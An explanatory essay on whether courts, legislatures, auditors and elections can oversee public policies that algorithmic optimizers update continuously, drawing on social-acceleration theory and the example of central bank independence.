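# Can democratic institutions oversee public policy that algorithms keep updating?

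## What a continuously updating policy is, and how slowly its overseers work

A *policy optimizer* is a computer procedure that chooses settings for a public policy to serve a stated objective. Legislators or officials choose the objective and the range of settings allowed. The procedure estimates from data which setting would serve the objective best, and revises its choice as new data arrive. Governments have used such procedures to set duck-hunting limits, and Greece used one to choose which arriving travellers to test for a virus.

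Courts and legislatures act far more slowly than a continuously updating policy changes. Suppose a rule changes every Monday. A resident who thinks the rule has wronged her goes to court, and the judge decides eighteen months later, after about 78 more versions. The legislature that authorized the rule faces voters every four years, so the rule changes more than 200 times between elections.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that older forms of government rested on "periodic legitimacy", in which a body receives authority, uses it, and must renew it at fixed intervals. Algorithmic systems alter governing decisions continuously, so periodic checks can neither track nor correct the changes, and a parliament that reviews these systems only once a session sees how they worked in the past. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa and the political theorist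 William Scheuerman had already built broader theories on the gap between fast societies and slow politics. The paper's argument is conceptual, and testing it requires figures for how slowly overseers work and a careful account of what exactly changes when a policy updates every Monday.

### The optimizer and its four layers

In symbols, at time $t$ the optimizer picks the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat{J}(a \mid D_t)$$

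Here $A$ is the set of permitted actions, $D_t$ is the data gathered up to time $t$, and $J$ is the objective, a score for how good an outcome is. The hat on $J$ marks an estimate, because nobody knows beforehand what an action will do and a statistical model, with parameters fitted to $D_t$, has to predict it. "Arg max" means the action with the highest predicted score. Once that action is in force, its results are added to the data, and the procedure runs again with $D_{t+1}$.

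Four layers of such a policy can change: the data and fitted parameters, the model, the permitted actions, and the objective. An invented example shows why it matters which layer changes.

A city lets an optimizer set the hourly parking price on one street every Monday. The council permits any price from €1 to €4 in half-euro steps. The optimizer's objective is to keep occupancy as close as possible to 85 percent, so that drivers can usually find a space. Its model predicts that demand would be 105 percent of the available spaces if parking were free, and that each euro charged lowers demand by 10 percentage points. The best price is therefore €2.

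Then an office block opens, and the sensors measure 95 percent occupancy at €2. The optimizer refits its parameters, raising the starting figure from 105 to 115 and the price to €3. Drivers pay more because the council's instruction is working as written.

Suppose instead that, in the same week, an engineer objects that price hardly deters office workers, and installs a model in which occupancy starts at 105 percent and falls by only 5 points for each euro charged. Both models reproduce the count of 95 percent at €2, the only price the city has tried since the offices opened, but the new model sets the price at €4 instead of €3. The engineer has made a technical decision that costs drivers an extra euro an hour. The data cannot yet settle whether it was right, and most council members could not judge it without expert help.

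Next, an official raises the ceiling from €4 to €8. The price doesn't change on Monday, because €4 still gives the predicted 85 percent. But the city has gained the power to charge its residents more than €4, and in the next crowded month the price may rise to €6 without anyone making another decision.

Finally, the city sets the optimizer to maximize revenue. The price jumps to €8, 35 percent of the spaces are empty, and revenue per space rises from €3.40 to €5.20 an hour. The city is using the same sensors and model to carry out a different policy, which voters might have rejected. If the ceiling had still been €4, the price would have stayed at €4 after the switch, and nobody could have detected the change by watching prices.

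The objective is political, unlike the sensor readings. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, notes that a pilot supervising an autopilot serves a goal no one disputes, a safe landing. When an algorithm has wide social effects, society must also settle trade-offs between competing values and agree on who gains and who loses. Speed limits already reflect such a settlement, since regulators do not set the limit at zero even though that would end road accidents.

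Rahwan adds that algorithms which learn from experience may shift the trade-offs they make beyond what their programmers intended. For instance, new data could lead an algorithm to put most of the parking bill on one poor district, even though its objective hadn't changed. This is one form of *policy drift*, a change in what a policy does without a formal decision to change it. Changes in the data layer usually need less political attention than changes in the objective, but they can still cause harm.

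### Learning in use, retraining, and fixed rules

How often the parameters change depends on the kind of system. Some systems learn while in use, so their parameters change with every parked car, too quickly for anyone to approve each version before it is used. Others keep the same parameters until engineers retrain them, perhaps once a quarter. Each retraining has a date, so a reviewer can test the new version before it takes effect.

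A fixed rule applied by computer differs from both. The rule "Refuse a permit to anyone with an unpaid fine" produces the same decision on the same facts until somebody rewrites it, and the computer isn't optimizing anything, even if it processes applications quickly.

Even a frozen model's effects can change. As Engin and colleagues note, a change in how an office collects its data can degrade a model's performance without anyone noticing. Conditions in the world can also drift from those the model was fitted to. A system that was open to inspection at launch may stop being so as it grows, is retrained or is put to a new use.

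The *update interval* is the time between changes to the policy in force. An optimizer that recalculates every night but keeps the same price for a month has an update interval of a month. The *review interval* is the time an oversight institution needs between full examinations of a policy. An examiner who wants to know why a particular driver paid €4 also needs the *version*, which is the exact code, parameters, settings and data state that produced that decision. A system that learns in use constantly creates new versions, which are lost unless someone stores them.

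### How long the overseers take

Elections check who governs and to what ends. Voters do not inspect parameters; Rahwan describes citizens as staying out of the details but keeping the power to replace the key people. Parliamentary terms in Europe generally run four to five years, according to ParlTime's *General management of parliamentary time*. Ridley-Castle (2023), in *Short, long, or in-between*, gives a wider range, from two years for the US House of Representatives to six for Liberia's. Some of this slowness is deliberate, because a government that faces the voters too often has little time to carry out its promises. An Act of 1694 required an English general election every three years. The constant campaigning led Parliament to extend the maximum to seven years in 1716, and the present British maximum of five dates from 1911.

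Between elections, the legislature controls the two layers with the most political weight, the objective and the permitted actions. It can fix both in the statute that delegates a decision, and alter them in a later statute. In the European Union, where the Parliament and the Council of national ministers normally legislate together, the average procedure in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that went to a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) reports that 86 percent of proposals passed at first reading, so the shorter average is the usual one. Both averages start from the formal proposal and exclude the months of drafting before it.

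Legislatures have quicker tools than statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) lists letters from members, committee hearings and the power over funding as ways for the US Congress to press an agency that is slow to issue rules. A committee could use the same tools on an agency whose algorithm concerns it. A statute can also schedule its own review. The EU AI Act's *Recital 174* (2024) calls for a yearly review of the law's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk systems, which the drafters expected to age faster than other parts, and an evaluation of the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

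Agencies write the detailed rules that implement a statute, and rulemaking procedure checks whether they have reasons and have heard from the people affected. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and, for significant rules, weighs costs against benefits and submits the draft to the White House budget office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is old and small, and GAO warns that it does not represent all rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* objects to arguing from outliers and reports a median of 401 days. Much of the difference arises because GAO counted from when an agency began work, while the Cato article counted from the first public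 notice.

Some of this time is useful. The budget office's review led to changes in 10 of the 12 drafts GAO tracked, and about half of those changes reached the text of the rule. Agencies can also skip steps when they must. In a later review, GAO counted 55 rules that agencies expedited in response to COVID-19, 41 of them under the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip advance notice. Major rules are supposed to wait 60 days before they take effect, but GAO found that when agencies set earlier dates, Congress had less time to consider the rules.

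Auditors check whether public bodies spent money lawfully and whether the spending achieved anything. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Our activities in 2025* (2026), its auditors test the EU's accounts and the legality of the underlying payments every year. They also examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of selected policies, which produced 26 special reports in 2025. A given policy may wait many years for an examination of this kind. Even the yearly audit covers payments made long before its results are published. The Court's *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from October 2025 to September 2026* (2025) gives 9 October 2025 as the date for the annual report on the 2024 financial year, 21 months after a payment made in the first week of January 2024.

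Courts check whether a public body acted within the law, but only if somebody sues. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) shows that an eighteen-month case is realistic. At the General Court, which hears most challenges by companies and individuals to acts of EU bodies, the average case took 18.5 months in 2024. In 2025 the raw average was 18.9 months, or 16 if a batch of 404 nearly identical cases is counted as one.

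The published average for English courts is much shorter, but it leaves out slow cases that are still waiting. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives a mean of 148 days from claim to final decision for judicial reviews lodged in 2025, but judges had by then heard only 100 of the 360 cases eligible for a final hearing. To reduce this distortion, Guy (2026), in *Are Judicial Reviews in the Planning Court Taking Too Long?*, looks at older claims. Planning cases lodged in 2022 and 2023 took a mean of 282 days to reach a hearing. Most judicial review claims never get that far. Of those lodged in 2025, judges at the first stage refused 920 permission to proceed and allowed 320, at least in part.

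| Institution | What it should check | Typical duration | Versions of a weekly rule in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Who governs, and to what ends | Europe: 4 to 5 years (ParlTime) | About 210 to 260 |
| Ordinary statute | The objective and the permitted actions | EU: 17 months at first reading, 39 at second (European Parliamentary Research Service) | About 74; about 170 |
| Agency rulemaking | The agency's reasons, and the objections of those affected | US: median 401 days from first notice (Cato Institute); average of about 4 years from the start of work (GAO) | About 57; about 210 |
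| Audit | Lawful spending, and value for money | EU: yearly, with the report nine months after the year ends (European Court of Auditors) | 52 in the audited year, about 40 more before the report |
| Judicial review | Whether a decision was lawful | EU General Court: 16 months in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union); English planning cases: 282 days to a hearing (Guy) | About 70; about 40 |

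Elections and yearly audits happen on a regular schedule. A statute, rule or lawsuit needs someone to start it, so the time it takes is only the minimum interval between reviews, and a policy that nobody challenges may go unexamined indefinitely.

The version counts can also overstate how much a policy has changed. If only the data layer changes, the parking price may change 200 times between two elections and still follow the policy that the council adopted. But if the objective changed even once, in the second week, every later price would follow a policy that the council never approved. Counting versions therefore cannot show whether oversight has failed. Judging that requires knowing, in each case, which layer changed and which institution saw the change in time to act.

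Often one body can detect a fault and another has the power to correct it. The European auditors can find a fault and recommend a remedy, but the Commission or a national government has to carry it out. A judge can strike down a decision, but only after someone who knows that something has changed brings a claim. Drivers would notice a price of €8 within the week. No one would bring a claim over the quiet switch to pursuing revenue under a €4 ceiling, which would come to light only if an auditor or a council member asked to read the algorithm's objective.

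## The theory of social acceleration and its critics

Hartmut Rosa and William Scheuerman argue that modern societies keep speeding up for reasons no government controls, while democratic decisions still take as long as people need to hear one another out. If they are right, overseers will fall further behind, and a city could not solve the problem just by hiring more auditors. Their critics doubt that speed is what makes a society hard to govern.

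### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

In *What Is Social Acceleration?* (2013), Rosa defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. The quantity can be kilometres travelled, jobs held over a working life, or activities done in an hour. Earlier writers usually studied one of these and treated the others as examples of it, so Rosa distinguishes three kinds.

*Technical acceleration* is the deliberate speeding up of processes that have a goal, such as transport, communication and production. Top travel speeds, for example, rose from about 15 kilometres an hour to well over 1,000. *The acceleration of social change* means that people change jobs, partners, homes and party loyalties increasingly often, though nobody planned this. *The acceleration of the pace of life* means that people do more in each hour, for example by eating fast food or doing two tasks at once, because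 they feel short of time.

That shortage is a puzzle, since faster technology ought to produce free time. Rosa's answer fits in a short formula:

$$T = \frac{Q}{v}$$

Here $Q$ is the quantity of things people do, $v$ is the speed at which they do them, and $T$ is the time they need. If a machine doubles $v$ and people keep $Q$ the same, they need half the time. If they also triple $Q$, they need one and a half times the original time. Technology therefore coincides with a shortage of time only when $Q$ grows by a larger factor than $v$. Rosa cites a 1975 survey of 2,406 Americans, in which owners of washing machines spent four minutes more at home each day than people without one. The comparison is weak evidence, because families with more laundry have more reason to buy a machine.

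Technology alone cannot explain why people do more. In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, a plan for a research project, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen sets out Rosa's explanation, a "circle of acceleration". New technology changes how people work and live together. As these changes speed up, people fear falling behind and crowd more into each day. This leaves them short of time, so they want technology that saves it, and the circle starts again.

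Rosa also identifies an outside "motor" for each kind of acceleration. The capitalist economy drives technology, and rising expectations drive the pace of life. Social change speeds up because society is divided into specialized systems, such as the economy, science and law, which each develop at their own speed.

Politics is one of these systems, and Rosa thinks it can't keep up. He calls this *desynchronization*: one social system runs too slowly to steer another. A factory can double its output with better machines, but a parliament can't speed up that way because its members must hear from those affected, compare options and sometimes change their minds. Meanwhile, it has more to decide, so in the formula above $Q$ rises while $v$ barely changes. Since a parliament has only so many sitting days, each issue gets less time.

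In a 2009 essay that Saward (2015) quotes in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, Rosa concludes that social, economic and technological change is now too fast for existing democratic institutions to steer. Elsewhere he calls it "politically impossible to plan and shape society over time", a line that the magazine Engelsberg Ideas quotes in *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?*

A policy optimizer complicates this account because governments use it, and it may help them keep pace with society. When the office block in the parking example opens, the optimizer changes the price by the following Monday without a council meeting. The gap in speed then reappears inside the state, between the executive officials who run the optimizer and the legislators and judges who have to check them.

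### How speed moves power to the executive

Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) addresses this internal gap. His argument begins with the separation of powers, in which, as van Kersbergen restates it, each branch is concerned with a different period. Legislators make general rules for the future and should deliberate without hurry. Judges consider what people have already done. The executive handles the present, so it needs to act quickly.

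Legislators can do their job only if they can roughly foresee what society will look like. Every statute assumes certain facts and goes out of date when they change. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (Scheuerman, 2002) argues that statutes, and even constitutions, go out of date sooner as social change speeds up. John Locke wanted his constitution for Carolina to remain "sacred and unalterable" and gave it no procedure for amendment. Legislators now rely increasingly on sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Scheuerman reads these clauses as an admission that statutes do not last long.

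One response is to write specific rules and amend them often. In the nineteenth century, US states filled their easily amended constitutions with detailed provisions on railroads and commerce, many of which soon became obsolete. The alternative is to write general rules and let others fill in the details as conditions change. In *Globalization and Exceptional Powers*, Scheuerman finds that legislatures have lost power almost everywhere in the advanced liberal world, while executives and administrative agencies have gained loosely defined powers to make law.

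The German jurist Carl Schmitt had described such a shift in the 1940s, when he wrote of a "motorized legislator". He argued that since the First World War governments had sped up lawmaking by simplifying its procedure, until they were using decrees for much of what statutes had done. Schmitt had been a prominent supporter of the Nazi regime. Scheuerman shares his worry about hurried law but looks for a remedy in stronger democratic institutions.

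In Scheuerman's account, speed favours the executive even if nobody plans it. According to a notice of his 2004 book on the website Rhuthmos (2016), checks and balances worked in the age of the horse and buggy, but the deliberateness that was once the strength of legislatures and courts may now be a liability.

The effect on courts is less clear than this summary suggests. In 2002 Scheuerman wrote that constitutional courts can gain power from acceleration. In his account, formal amendment is so burdensome that judges update the constitution by giving new meanings to old phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment". He regards this as a practical response to a real problem, but he fears that it takes decisions about fundamental changes away from voters.

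Executive power may also have grown for reasons unrelated to speed. The legal scholar Stephen Griffin, whom Scheuerman discusses, traces many of the US constitution's recent troubles to the rise of the welfare state. Scheuerman replies that free-market governments, such as Margaret Thatcher's in Britain and Augusto Pinochet's in Chile, also intervened heavily in economic and social life, and that their law has to adapt to rapid change too. Shrinking the welfare state would therefore not remove the problem. But his reply leaves open how much of this growth comes from speed and how much from the range of things modern governments do.

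Scheuerman accepts that executives may cope with speed better than legislatures, but he resists giving them more power. According to Saward, he would strengthen the state's constitutional capacities, decentralize regulation so that it can adjust itself more readily, and make citizens and legislatures better able to deliberate and decide. In a city where an algorithm sets parking prices, that might mean giving the council its own engineers, who could read the algorithm's objective and test a new model before it sets prices.

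He returned to the subject in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), which examines the assumptions about time behind early modern and contemporary versions of the doctrine. There he compares the separation of powers to finely tuned clockwork that acceleration disrupts. If the comparison is apt, a faster executive may cause trouble even when it makes good decisions, because it is out of step with the other branches.

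### Saward's reply, and kinder views of speed

The political theorist Michael Saward thinks Rosa and Scheuerman are too quick to conclude that speed leads to a loss of control. He sees no general link between speed and steering capacity, which is a state's ability to direct or regulate something. He sorts what states try to govern by whether it moves fast or slowly, whether it stays inside a state's borders, and whether it is easy or hard for the state to steer. Any combination is possible. For example, a state may manage to regulate volatile investment decisions by companies on its territory, while governments have struggled with population ageing and global warming, which develop over decades. Refugees approaching Australia by boat did not travel fast either, and successive governments found the practical and ethical choices very hard.

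These examples show that slow problems can also escape control and that governments can control some fast ones. A government may still find any given problem harder to control if it moves faster. Global warming is hard partly because many states must act together, and it would hardly be easier if the same warming took only ten years. Testing whether speed adds difficulty would require comparing similar policies that change at different speeds.

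Saward also objects that the theory leaves little room for politicians to influence how fast politics seems to move. A mayor may announce an immediate response while consulting widely in private, or appear calm and methodical in public while privately pushing through a quick decision. Citizens can contest the pace too, as Spanish anti-austerity protesters did when they declared that they would go slowly because they wanted to go far.

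The point applies directly to policy optimizers, because someone chooses the update interval. The council could have asked for a new parking price once a year instead of every Monday. An official who complains that the system changes too fast for the council to follow is therefore describing a decision that people made and could reverse. Managing appearances has limits, though, because a reassuring speech by the mayor does not reduce the number of versions that a judge must reconstruct.

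Finally, Saward argues that writers on acceleration usually have one kind of democracy in mind, a national state built around periodic elections, which leaves them to choose between speeding democracy up and slowing the world down. Speeding up tends to mean consulting fewer people, and at some point a minimal democracy becomes a sham. Saward instead treats democracy as a design problem. He asks which institutions, in which order, would let a community respond to rapid change while keeping or widening inclusive deliberation. He proposes a *slow democracy*, whose minimum standard is that members of a political community ultimately determine common decisions as equals.

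Several of Saward's devices build time into the procedure. Parliamentary committees examine bills away from pressure by ministers and business, and the law provides pauses for public comment or pilot projects. Citizens' juries, deliberative polls and participatory budgets (which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil) let people work through a question together. He would also shift decisions to local governments and to self-governing bodies such as schools and worker cooperatives.

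Other parts of the design prevent a hurried majority from changing some matters. A constitution might guarantee a minimum income or protect local languages, and ordinary law might shelter particular industries or ways of life. For the same reason, Saward defends some unelected institutions, including central banks and a proposed "Tribunate" to represent future generations. He also asks scholars to practise "slow theory" by studying a place and its customs before they design a democracy for it.

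Saward concedes that no single device would be enough and that the pessimists are not entirely wrong. He gives no example of a built-in pause keeping a fast policy under control, and he says little about how a pause could harm people waiting for help. Still, his devices suit the layers of an optimizer well. The city could try a new model on one street for a month and require public comment before anyone changed the objective, without stopping the weekly price changes.

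The political theorists William Connolly and Simon Glezos take a more favourable view of speed. As Saward reports, Connolly holds that differences of pace between parts of society can benefit democracy. Saward objects that this argument amounts to a very general call for active and creative citizenship. Glezos argues that technical acceleration creates new problems for democratic government but also new tools, some of which let more people take part in politics. For instance, a city could publish every version of its parking policy as it took effect, and residents could compare their own street with others the same day.

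In *When Is Democracy?*, Barbehön and Gebhardt (2026) question the idea of time on which the debate relies. Rosa's definition treats time as a quantity that clocks measure. They argue that people also make political time, through calendars, deadlines and stories of progress, and they cite the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar's work on how talk about time helps legitimize power. Counting the versions of a rule between two elections also relies on clock time, so their criticism is one more reason not to take a high count as proof that oversight has failed.

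### Van Kersbergen's dilemma

Van Kersbergen accepts much of the theory but finds that it lacks causal and empirical precision. In Rosa's account, each kind of acceleration drives the others and none comes first, so almost any change will fit the theory. Rosa acknowledges the difficulty and suggests treating the shortage of time as the starting point for the sake of analysis. Van Kersbergen notes that this doesn't explain where the shortage came from, and proposes treating technology as the main trigger. He also complains that the literature relies on anecdotes and broad generalizations, and that no data set covers all three kinds of acceleration.

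He draws a dilemma from the theory. A government under time pressure can speed up by bypassing democratic procedures, or it can follow them and fail to solve the problem. It may lose public trust either way, because citizens expect democracy to be both fair and effective. Van Kersbergen and Vis (2022) had already stated the dilemma in *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, a comparison of Denmark and the Netherlands.

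Van Kersbergen regards much delegation as a way to make decisions faster but less democratically. His examples include delegation to independent regulators, private organizations and public-private networks. Whether a policy optimizer belongs on that list depends on who controls each of its layers. A legislature can take its time over the objective and the permitted actions, and let only the parameters change every week. If officials respect that division, the government can act quickly without bypassing anyone, which avoids the dilemma. But if engineers settle political questions by changing the model, or officials quietly extend the permitted actions, the optimizer becomes the kind of bypass that van Kersbergen describes.

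Van Kersbergen's five-year project, SLOMODEMO (short for "Slow-Motion Democracy"), aims to supply the missing evidence. The European Research Council awarded it DKK 18.6 million, according to Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?* The project covers 2000 to 2024 in Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. To measure acceleration, he plans to combine indicators such as the average lifetime of software, changes in types of employment, and the time people spend sleeping and eating.

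The researchers also plan to track how often lawmakers change the law on employment, education, the internet and AI. Van Kersbergen expects laws to go out of date sooner, and to need more amendments, where society changes faster. The two older fields, employment and education, are important for this test because a new technology would lead to a burst of new law however fast society was changing.

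Survey experiments will examine the dilemma more directly. In one, citizens and local politicians will read about a new treatment for a fatal disease. The descriptions will vary in whether the treatment's possible side effects take one year or four to study, and in whether the disease affects a small number of people or a rapidly rising number. Participants will then say whether the government should bypass normal democratic procedures to allow the treatment. In another, participants will answer questions about who should decide while pressing a button every time the number 5 scrolls past. If the distraction makes them favour less inclusive decisions, then mental strain can weaken support for democratic procedure even when the problem is no more urgent.

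By mid-2026, neither Aarhus University's project page, *Slow-Motion Democracy*, nor the European Union's grant record on CORDIS, *Slow-motion democracy in a fast-moving world*, listed any results, so the dilemma is still a hypothesis.

### Predictions for an optimizer run by the executive

Suppose a legislature passes a statute under which an executive agency runs a policy optimizer. If Scheuerman is right, political choices will gradually shift to the agency. The statute will describe the objective loosely, and officials or their contractors will later change the objective or the permitted actions without a vote. The prediction fails if the legislature clearly defines both the objective and the permitted actions, and officials keep to them for years, so that only the data and fitted parameters change.

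Rosa's theory suggests that reviews will come too late to steer the policy. By the time an auditor reports or a judge rules, the agency would have replaced the version under review, and the finding would not affect later versions. Evidence that the reviewed version is obsolete is not enough to confirm this, because a judgment about a parking price from eighteen months ago can still constrain today's price if it forbids an objective that the city still uses.

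Scheuerman's work supports two opposite expectations about courts. Judges may lose influence because nobody can reconstruct the version of a policy that harmed a claimant, or they may gain influence by developing rules for algorithms where legislatures have passed none.

If speed itself weakens control, overseers should do worst with policies that change every week, better with those that change once a year, and best with a fixed rule. Saward gives no reason to expect that order. A fixed rule that went uncorrected for years would support him, as would a fast optimizer that remained under control. A few cases from different countries and fields are not enough to measure the effect of speed, but they can show whether speed reliably predicts where oversight fails.

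Lastly, Van Kersbergen's dilemma implies that a policy will respond later and serve its objective less well if legislators insist on approving each change, and that the agency will escape democratic control if they don't. A government that obtained quick updates while the legislature kept control of the objective and the permitted actions would be a counterexample. So would a pause for review that did almost no harm. A fair assessment of that harm has to count the people hurt by the delay as well as those it protects from a bad update.

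## Central bank independence as a model for delegating fast decisions

Van Kersbergen's dilemma implies that a government must choose between acting quickly and deciding democratically. Central banking is the best-known attempt to do both. Elected politicians set a goal, usually an inflation rate, and a committee of unelected experts changes interest rates as often as it needs to meet it. Economists call this *instrument independence*, because the bank chooses the instrument but not the goal.

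A central bank's decisions have the same four layers as a policy optimizer's, and Britain has almost thirty years' experience of dividing those layers between politicians and experts. A central bank is not strictly a policy optimizer, because its committee members argue and vote, and they may overrule their computer models.

### Who decides what at the Bank of England

Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. The government then handed that decision to the Bank of England, and Parliament made the change law in the *Bank of England Act 1998*. In monetary policy, the Act requires the Bank first to keep prices stable and then, where that duty allows, to support the government's economic policy, including its goals for growth and jobs.

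Parliament requires the Treasury to specify what "price stability" means at least once a year. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a target of 2 percent for the annual rise in consumer prices, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026).

The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee pursues the target by setting Bank Rate, which influences what households and firms pay to borrow. It normally decides eight times a year. The Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026) gives its decision for November 2026. The Bank of England lists nine members: the Governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders whom the Chancellor appoints. The Bank of England's *The BoE Act* explains that a Treasury observer may attend and speak but not vote.

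The Bank of England's staff update the data and revise the forecasting models without asking ministers, while the Chancellor controls the objective. The Bank and the Chancellor share control over what the Bank may do to meet it. Since 2009 the Bank has also created money to buy bonds, a policy called *quantitative easing*, and the Chancellor's yearly letter confirms that the facility holding the bonds may stay in place.

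This division partly supports Scheuerman's prediction that speed moves political choices to the executive. Parliament defined the objective loosely and left a minister to set the numerical target. But the minister is an elected politician who acts in public, and the target has stayed at 2 percent since 2003, through more than 200 interest-rate decisions.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining the cause, the Bank's response and how long inflation should take to return to target. The economist Charlie Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation would be that far off target perhaps 40 to 60 percent of the time. Yet ten years passed before the first letter, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). Inflation was unusually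 steady in those years. It has been much less steady since, and the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) dates from September 2026.

A bad result triggers the open letter, whereas a yearly audit happens regardless of results. A city could copy this rule by requiring its parking office to explain itself publicly whenever occupancy was more than 10 percentage points away from the 85 percent target. That would expose a failing model within weeks, but not a policy that reached 85 percent by pricing out poorer drivers, because the trigger measures only the stated objective.

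Committee members also answer questions from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which opened an inquiry into the whole arrangement in September 2026. Its *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) puts average inflation at 2.5 percent since independence, against 7.3 percent between 1967 and 1997. The comparison cannot show how much independence contributed to the fall, because the earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s and Britain had already adopted an inflation target in 1992. Inflation has also been above target for most of the past five years.

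*Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Act gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank by order in emergencies. The Treasury must first consult the Governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require the order. The order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. Ministers can therefore act at once but need Parliament's approval to keep control of interest rates.

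### Canada's five-year review

Britain's yearly remit letter to the Bank of England is unusual. The Bank told the Treasury Committee that other countries review their central bank's remit perhaps every five years, ABC Money reports. Canada reviews its remit every five years, so about 40 scheduled rate decisions fall between reviews.

The latest review took several years. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* describes research on supply shocks, housing costs and how to measure underlying inflation. The Bank also asked the public for its views. According to its *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*, inflation had stayed around 2 percent for the 25 years before the pandemic, but COVID-19 tested the framework as never before.

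On 5 November 2026 the Canadian government and the Bank of Canada agreed to keep the 2 percent inflation target, at the middle of a range from 1 to 3 percent, until December 2031. The Bank could still act while the target was under review. Lord (2026) reports in *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* that the Bank had raised its interest rate to 2.5 percent eight days before the agreement, after inflation reached 3.1 percent in September.

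Some of the wording around the target appears to have changed. In the 2021 agreement, the two sides accepted joint responsibility for "promoting maximum sustainable employment" (Bank of Canada, 2021). The new agreement omits that phrase, according to Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Adjusts Inflation Metrics to Support 2 Per Cent Target*. But Lord reports that the Bank keeps some flexibility to support growth and a healthy labour market, so the practical effect is uncertain.

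Head Topics also reports that the Bank is going back to an older measure of underlying inflation, which leaves out eight groups of items, including gasoline and mortgage interest. Like the engineer's new parking model, a change of measure can lead officials to set a different rate while the target stays the same. Even a careful review of the objective therefore leaves important technical choices with the Bank.

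### Why a government might tie its own hands

Binder (2015) notes in *Politicians or Technocrats* that the standard theoretical argument for delegating monetary policy concerns *time inconsistency*. A policy is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it today but also to abandon it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in 1983.

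Suppose the government's loss in each period is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, measured in percentage points above the ideal rate, and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages. The squared term means each extra point of inflation above the ideal rate does more harm than the last. The other term is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than expected, wages buy less, so labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The positive number $b$ measures how much the government values that benefit.

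By the time the government chooses $\pi$, people have signed their contracts, so it takes $\pi^e$ as given. It keeps raising inflation until the extra harm equals the extra benefit:

$$\frac{dL}{d\pi} = \pi - b = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = b$$

But workers and firms can anticipate this. They expect inflation of $b$ and set wages to match, so the surprise term is zero and no extra hiring follows. The government is left with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$.

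If $b$ is 4, inflation ends up 4 points too high and the loss is 8. If the government had promised $\pi = 0$ and kept its promise, and people had believed it, the loss would have been 0. But once people believe the promise and $\pi^e = 0$, the government does even better by breaking it and choosing $\pi = 4$, which gives a loss of $8 - 16 = -8$. Everyone can see this temptation, so nobody believes the promise.

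In this model, delegating to an independent central banker helps only if the banker is less tempted to inflate than the government or faces a penalty for missing the target. A banker with a $b$ of 1 would choose inflation of 1, and society's loss would fall from 8 to one half. A banker who shared the government's $b$ of 4 and faced no penalty would also choose inflation of 4, so independence alone would not reduce the loss.

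Politicians may have less public-spirited reasons to delegate. In *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) study a government seeking re-election by voters who judge its competence by inflation and unemployment. In their model, a central bank that is tough on inflation improves the government's chances, so governments prefer bankers who are more averse to inflation than is best for society. If so, politicians' willingness to give up a power does not prove that the terms are good for society.

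### Why the argument does not depend on speed

The formula doesn't include the length of a period, which could be a week or five years. The result depends on people committing to wages before the government chooses inflation. A government that could change interest rates every hour would face the same temptation as one that changed them once a year.

Blinder (1997), in *Is Government Too Political?*, calls the pace at the US Federal Reserve, where he had been vice chairman, "deliberate, sometimes plodding", and contrasts it with the fast pace of the White House. Central banks do not owe their reputation to speed, so supporters of a policy optimizer cannot justify insulating it from politicians merely by saying that it has to act quickly.

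In some fields the time-inconsistency argument even counts against an optimizer. Kydland and Prescott were criticizing policymakers who choose whatever looks best in each new situation, and a policy optimizer does that every time it runs. A benefits agency, for example, might promise six months of rent support to claimants who take a job. Once they have started work, cutting the support saves money and can no longer affect their decision to take the job. An optimizer instructed to save money would make the cut, and the next group of claimants would have reason to distrust the promise.

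A better model might predict that later reaction and keep the support in place. The legislature could guarantee the promise more firmly by barring the optimizer from cutting the support, while still letting it adjust other things every week.

### Blinder's proposal for other policies

Blinder usually defended central bank independence by arguing that monetary policy is fairly technical, that its effects take a long time to appear, and that the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefits. Then he noticed that much the same is true of taxes, health and the environment, where elected politicians make the main decisions. He concluded that the case for independence was sound and that governments might apply it more widely.

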